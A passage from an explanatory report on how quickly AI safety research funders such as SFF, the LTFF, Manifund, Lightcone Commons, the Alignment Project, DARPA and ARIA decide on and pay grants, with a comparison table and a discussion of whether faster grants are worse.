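*Find funding fast*, a 2026 Manifund post, advertises other quick options, including a new $1 million round and a program of $10,000 grants. The researcher Leo Gao launched the grant program on the same day he shared his plan for it, and he had made ten grants by the time of the post.

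### What speeds private grants up and what slows them down

Speed seems to depend most on how many people must agree. A speculator or regrantor can choose a project alone, the LTFF usually needed two people, and a DARPA award needs at least three, including the contracting officer. Private funders can also approach a promising group directly, as with the Forethought grant, and skip the months a public agency takes to announce a call and wait for proposals.

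Short application forms also save some time. Open Philanthropy used a 300-word form to filter out weak ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal, and DARPA uses abstracts for the same purpose. Private funders save more time later, because they can accept a simple budget without auditing every salary.

Fixed rounds delay funding even when evaluation is quick. A group that misses SFF's April deadline may wait a year for the next main round, although it can still get a speculation grant. Lightcone Commons, the platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, is meant to shorten this wait. Several donors consider the same applications and share the cost of projects they all like. Applications for the first round were due by August 22, with recommendations promised by October 22 and payment within two months after that. Further rounds would follow every three months.

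That is 61 days to a recommendation and at most about 122 days to payment, roughly half of SFF's schedule. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program that used the same software, had a similar 60-day target. But donors who work together can delay one another. If one changes a budget at the end of a Lightcone round, the others may respond with changes of their own, and nobody pays until all approve. Chosen individuals can make immediate grants for projects that can't wait.

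The recipient's legal status is the closest private equivalent to DARPA's compliance rules. A charity can easily fund another registered charity but must do more checks before funding an individual or a company. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes a common obstacle for recipients without charitable status, which must find a fiscal sponsor before they can receive money from a donor-advised fund. Many wealthy people give through these funds, which are accounts at a charity that they can use only for charitable purposes. A for-profit startup may therefore find a DARPA OT easier to obtain than a donation, while the opposite may be true for a small nonprofit.

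A few donors provide much of the money. Tallinn pays for all of SFF's speculation grants, and he and Moskovitz planned to take part in the first Lightcone round. An applicant who approaches three funders may be asking the same two people. The evaluators overlap as well. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz writes that he would evaluate applications for the new platform and that he had taken part in SFF's process four times.

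The loss of a large donor affects other funders. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, collapsed in November 2022, the LTFF received more applications and each decision became harder. The donor base has since widened. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give $100 million in 2026.

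### The Alignment Project: public and private money in one call

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments and private donors. Its partners include ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers could ask for up to £1 million.

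A researcher sends one application to all these funders at once. The cost is that the private money moves at the pace of a public call. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* (2025) gives the planned schedule for the first round:

| Step | Planned date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---:|
| Launch | July 30, 2025 | 0 |
| First application due | September 10 | 42 |
| Shortlist | September 17 | 49 |
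| Full application due | October 15 | 77 |
| Decision | November 5 to 19 | 98 to 112 |

The institute received more than 800 applications and would have had to assess over 110 a day for a week to keep to its schedule. It shortlisted 101, helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60, about 59% of the shortlist. The other 700 or so applicants did not have to write a full proposal.

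The four weeks of help delay the decision but may shorten the negotiation that follows, because staff can question an unrealistic budget earlier. The institute doesn't appear to have published when it signed the 60 agreements, so this can't be checked.

When the AI Security Institute announced the awards, it promised to open another round in the summer of 2026. Its project website, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A team that waited for the summer round so it could prepare would have lost its chance to apply.

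In an earlier grant call, the AI Security Institute (2025) also aimed to decide 8 to 10 weeks after the first application, but it typically allowed two weeks for the full application instead of four.

### All the routes side by side

Times in the table below are measured from the deadline for full proposals or, for open calls, from the day an application arrives. The exception is Manifund, whose times start when a regrantor has chosen a project. "No data" means no usable figure was found in public sources.

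| Route | Award size | Clock used | Target, days | Observed, days | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| DARPA BAA: AIQ | About $3.7 million | Deadline to signature | 155 (start of work) | 275 | DARPA; SAM Daily |
| DARPA BAA: SABER | About $3.9 million | Deadline to signature | No data | 271 | HigherGov |
| DARPA accelerated award | Up to $2 million | Proposal to signature | 58 | No data | DARPA |
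| DARPA OT: CLARA | Up to $2 million | Deadline to signature | 60 | No data | DARPA |
| DARPA OT: AI Exploration | Up to $1 million | Deadline to start of work | At most 60 | No data | DARPA |
| IARPA BAA | No data | – | No data | No data | – |
| Defense SBIR and STTR | About $735,000 on average | Deadline to signature | 180 | 180 or less for about 74% | GAO |
| DARPA prize: AIxCC advance | $1 million | Deadline to award | No data | 63 | DARPA |
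| ARIA: TA1.1 | About £250,000 on average | Deadline to signature | No data | 77 to 175 (median 108) | ARIA |
| ARIA: TA2, first phase | About £100,000 | Deadline to signature | 58 | 71 and 79 | ARIA |
| Alignment Project | Up to £1 million | Full application to decision | 21 to 35 | No data | AI Security Institute |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | Full proposal to decision | About 60 | No data | Open Philanthropy |
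| SFF main round, 2026 | $240,000 (2025 median) | Deadline to recommendation | 132 to 161 | No data | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| SFF speculation grant | $40,000 (2025 median) | Request to decision | 7 at best, no limit | No data | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| LTFF, 2022–23 | About $35,000 on average | Application to decision | 21 for most | Median 29 | Application form; *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* |
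| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly under $150,000 | Application to decision | None yet | No data | EA Funds |
| Manifund regrant | $6,500 (median) | Recommendation to payment | Under 7 "when needed" | No data | Manifund |
| Lightcone Commons | No data | Deadline to recommendation | 61 | No data | *Lightcone Commons* |

Government agencies have published more usable dates than private funders, largely because they must disclose their contracts. Of the seven private routes, only the LTFF has a measured time, and that fund has closed.

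Public calls can also be timed from their announcement. Of the 22 agreements that appear to belong to ARIA's TA1.1, 21 took 124 to 169 days and the other took 222. SRI's AIQ award took 345 days and BAE's SABER award took 326. The Alignment Project planned to decide within 98 to 112 days and sign agreements later, so its schedule looks much like TA1.1's.

The fastest and slowest rows cover very different purchases. Manifund's median grant might pay a researcher for a few weeks, whereas Kitware's AIQ contract is worth more than 500 such grants and supports a team for three years. A week of checks could cost almost as much as a $6,500 grant, and the donor loses little if the project fails. For a $4 million contract, the same checks are a trivial expense and may prevent a large loss.

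The LTFF took a median of 29 days to decide on awards of roughly $150,000 or less. In the first phase of TA2, ARIA planned to tell applicants the result after 30 days. If it met that date, it then took about six more weeks to sign. For small awards, most of ARIA's extra time therefore seems to come after the decision, when a private funder has less to negotiate.

For mid-sized grants, the public agency may well be faster. TA1.1 took a median of 108 days to reach a signed agreement, while SFF planned to take at least 132 days just to recommend grants of a broadly similar size. SFF can provide some money sooner through a speculation grant, but that usually covers only part of the request.

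The gap looks widest for multi-million awards. DARPA took about 270 days to sign its AIQ and SABER contracts, while Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aimed to decide in about 60. But the 60 days is a target, not an observed time, and SABER involved secret work and coincided with a government shutdown. Some of the difference is probably real, because Coefficient Giving has no equivalent of DARPA's price examination, but nobody outside the organization can say how much.

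### Do faster decisions lead to worse grants?

A funder that decides in a week has less time to notice a flawed method or an incapable team. But a slow funder may lose its best applicants. EA Funds argues that people who can't get an answer in time choose safer options, such as a PhD or a secure job.

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. Fast Grants, a private program for COVID-19 research, began in April 2020 and made its first decisions within 48 hours. Its organizers, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, surveyed recipients and reported the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

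Those answers suggest that quick money was useful, but they are weak evidence of whether the program chose well. The organizers surveyed only people they had funded, who had reason to be grateful, and did not compare them with similar scientists who had slower grants. A project can also depend entirely on a grant and still produce poor research. A delay of a few months was unusually harmful during the pandemic, but it may not be for work on a mathematical theory of neural networks.

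SFF's records offer a more direct test, because a slower group reviews the speculators' quick decisions. Judged by that group's recommendations, the speculators rarely gave an organization too much. The 2025 results include 82 speculation grants worth about $7.7 million. In seven cases, the speculation grant exceeded the amount the round later recommended, by a total of $590,000, or about 8% of all the speculation money.

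Two features of the data make the speculators' judgment look better than it is. The published list contains only organizations that the round recommended, so it would omit a quick grant to a group that the Recommenders then rejected completely. At least five of the 2025 Recommenders were also on that year's list of speculators. Speculators are also rewarded for predicting the Recommenders' views, so agreement between the two groups doesn't prove that either is right about the research.

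Manifund judges its grants by their outcomes. Its regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023, soon after the group started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and Manifund estimates that its early stake would now be "worth" $7.6 million, more than all its regranting up to that point. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) adds that the regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its largest.

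This is a good example of an early grant to a group that other funders later wanted to support, but it is weaker evidence about speed. Manifund picked its examples after seeing which organizations had succeeded, and a large later grant reflects a group's appeal to donors more than the value of its research. Apollo Research, another of Manifund's successes, had already raised $2 million elsewhere, so it might have done just as well without the $335,000 it got from regrantors.

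People who made quick grants have also raised concerns about them. The LTFF's outgoing chair saw no particular sign that grant quality had fallen as the number of grants rose, but described a change from lively discussion to solitary work. A former manager, replying to the chair, was skeptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Some Manifund regrantors disclose in their public notes that they work with the recipient. Disclosure helps, but with only one approver, nobody else has to agree that the grant is a good idea.

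A funder could test the question properly at little cost by asking one expert to make a quick decision on every proposal in a round, recording those decisions privately, and then running its normal review. It would fund everything that either method chose and, two years later, ask outside researchers to rate the projects without telling them which method had picked each one.
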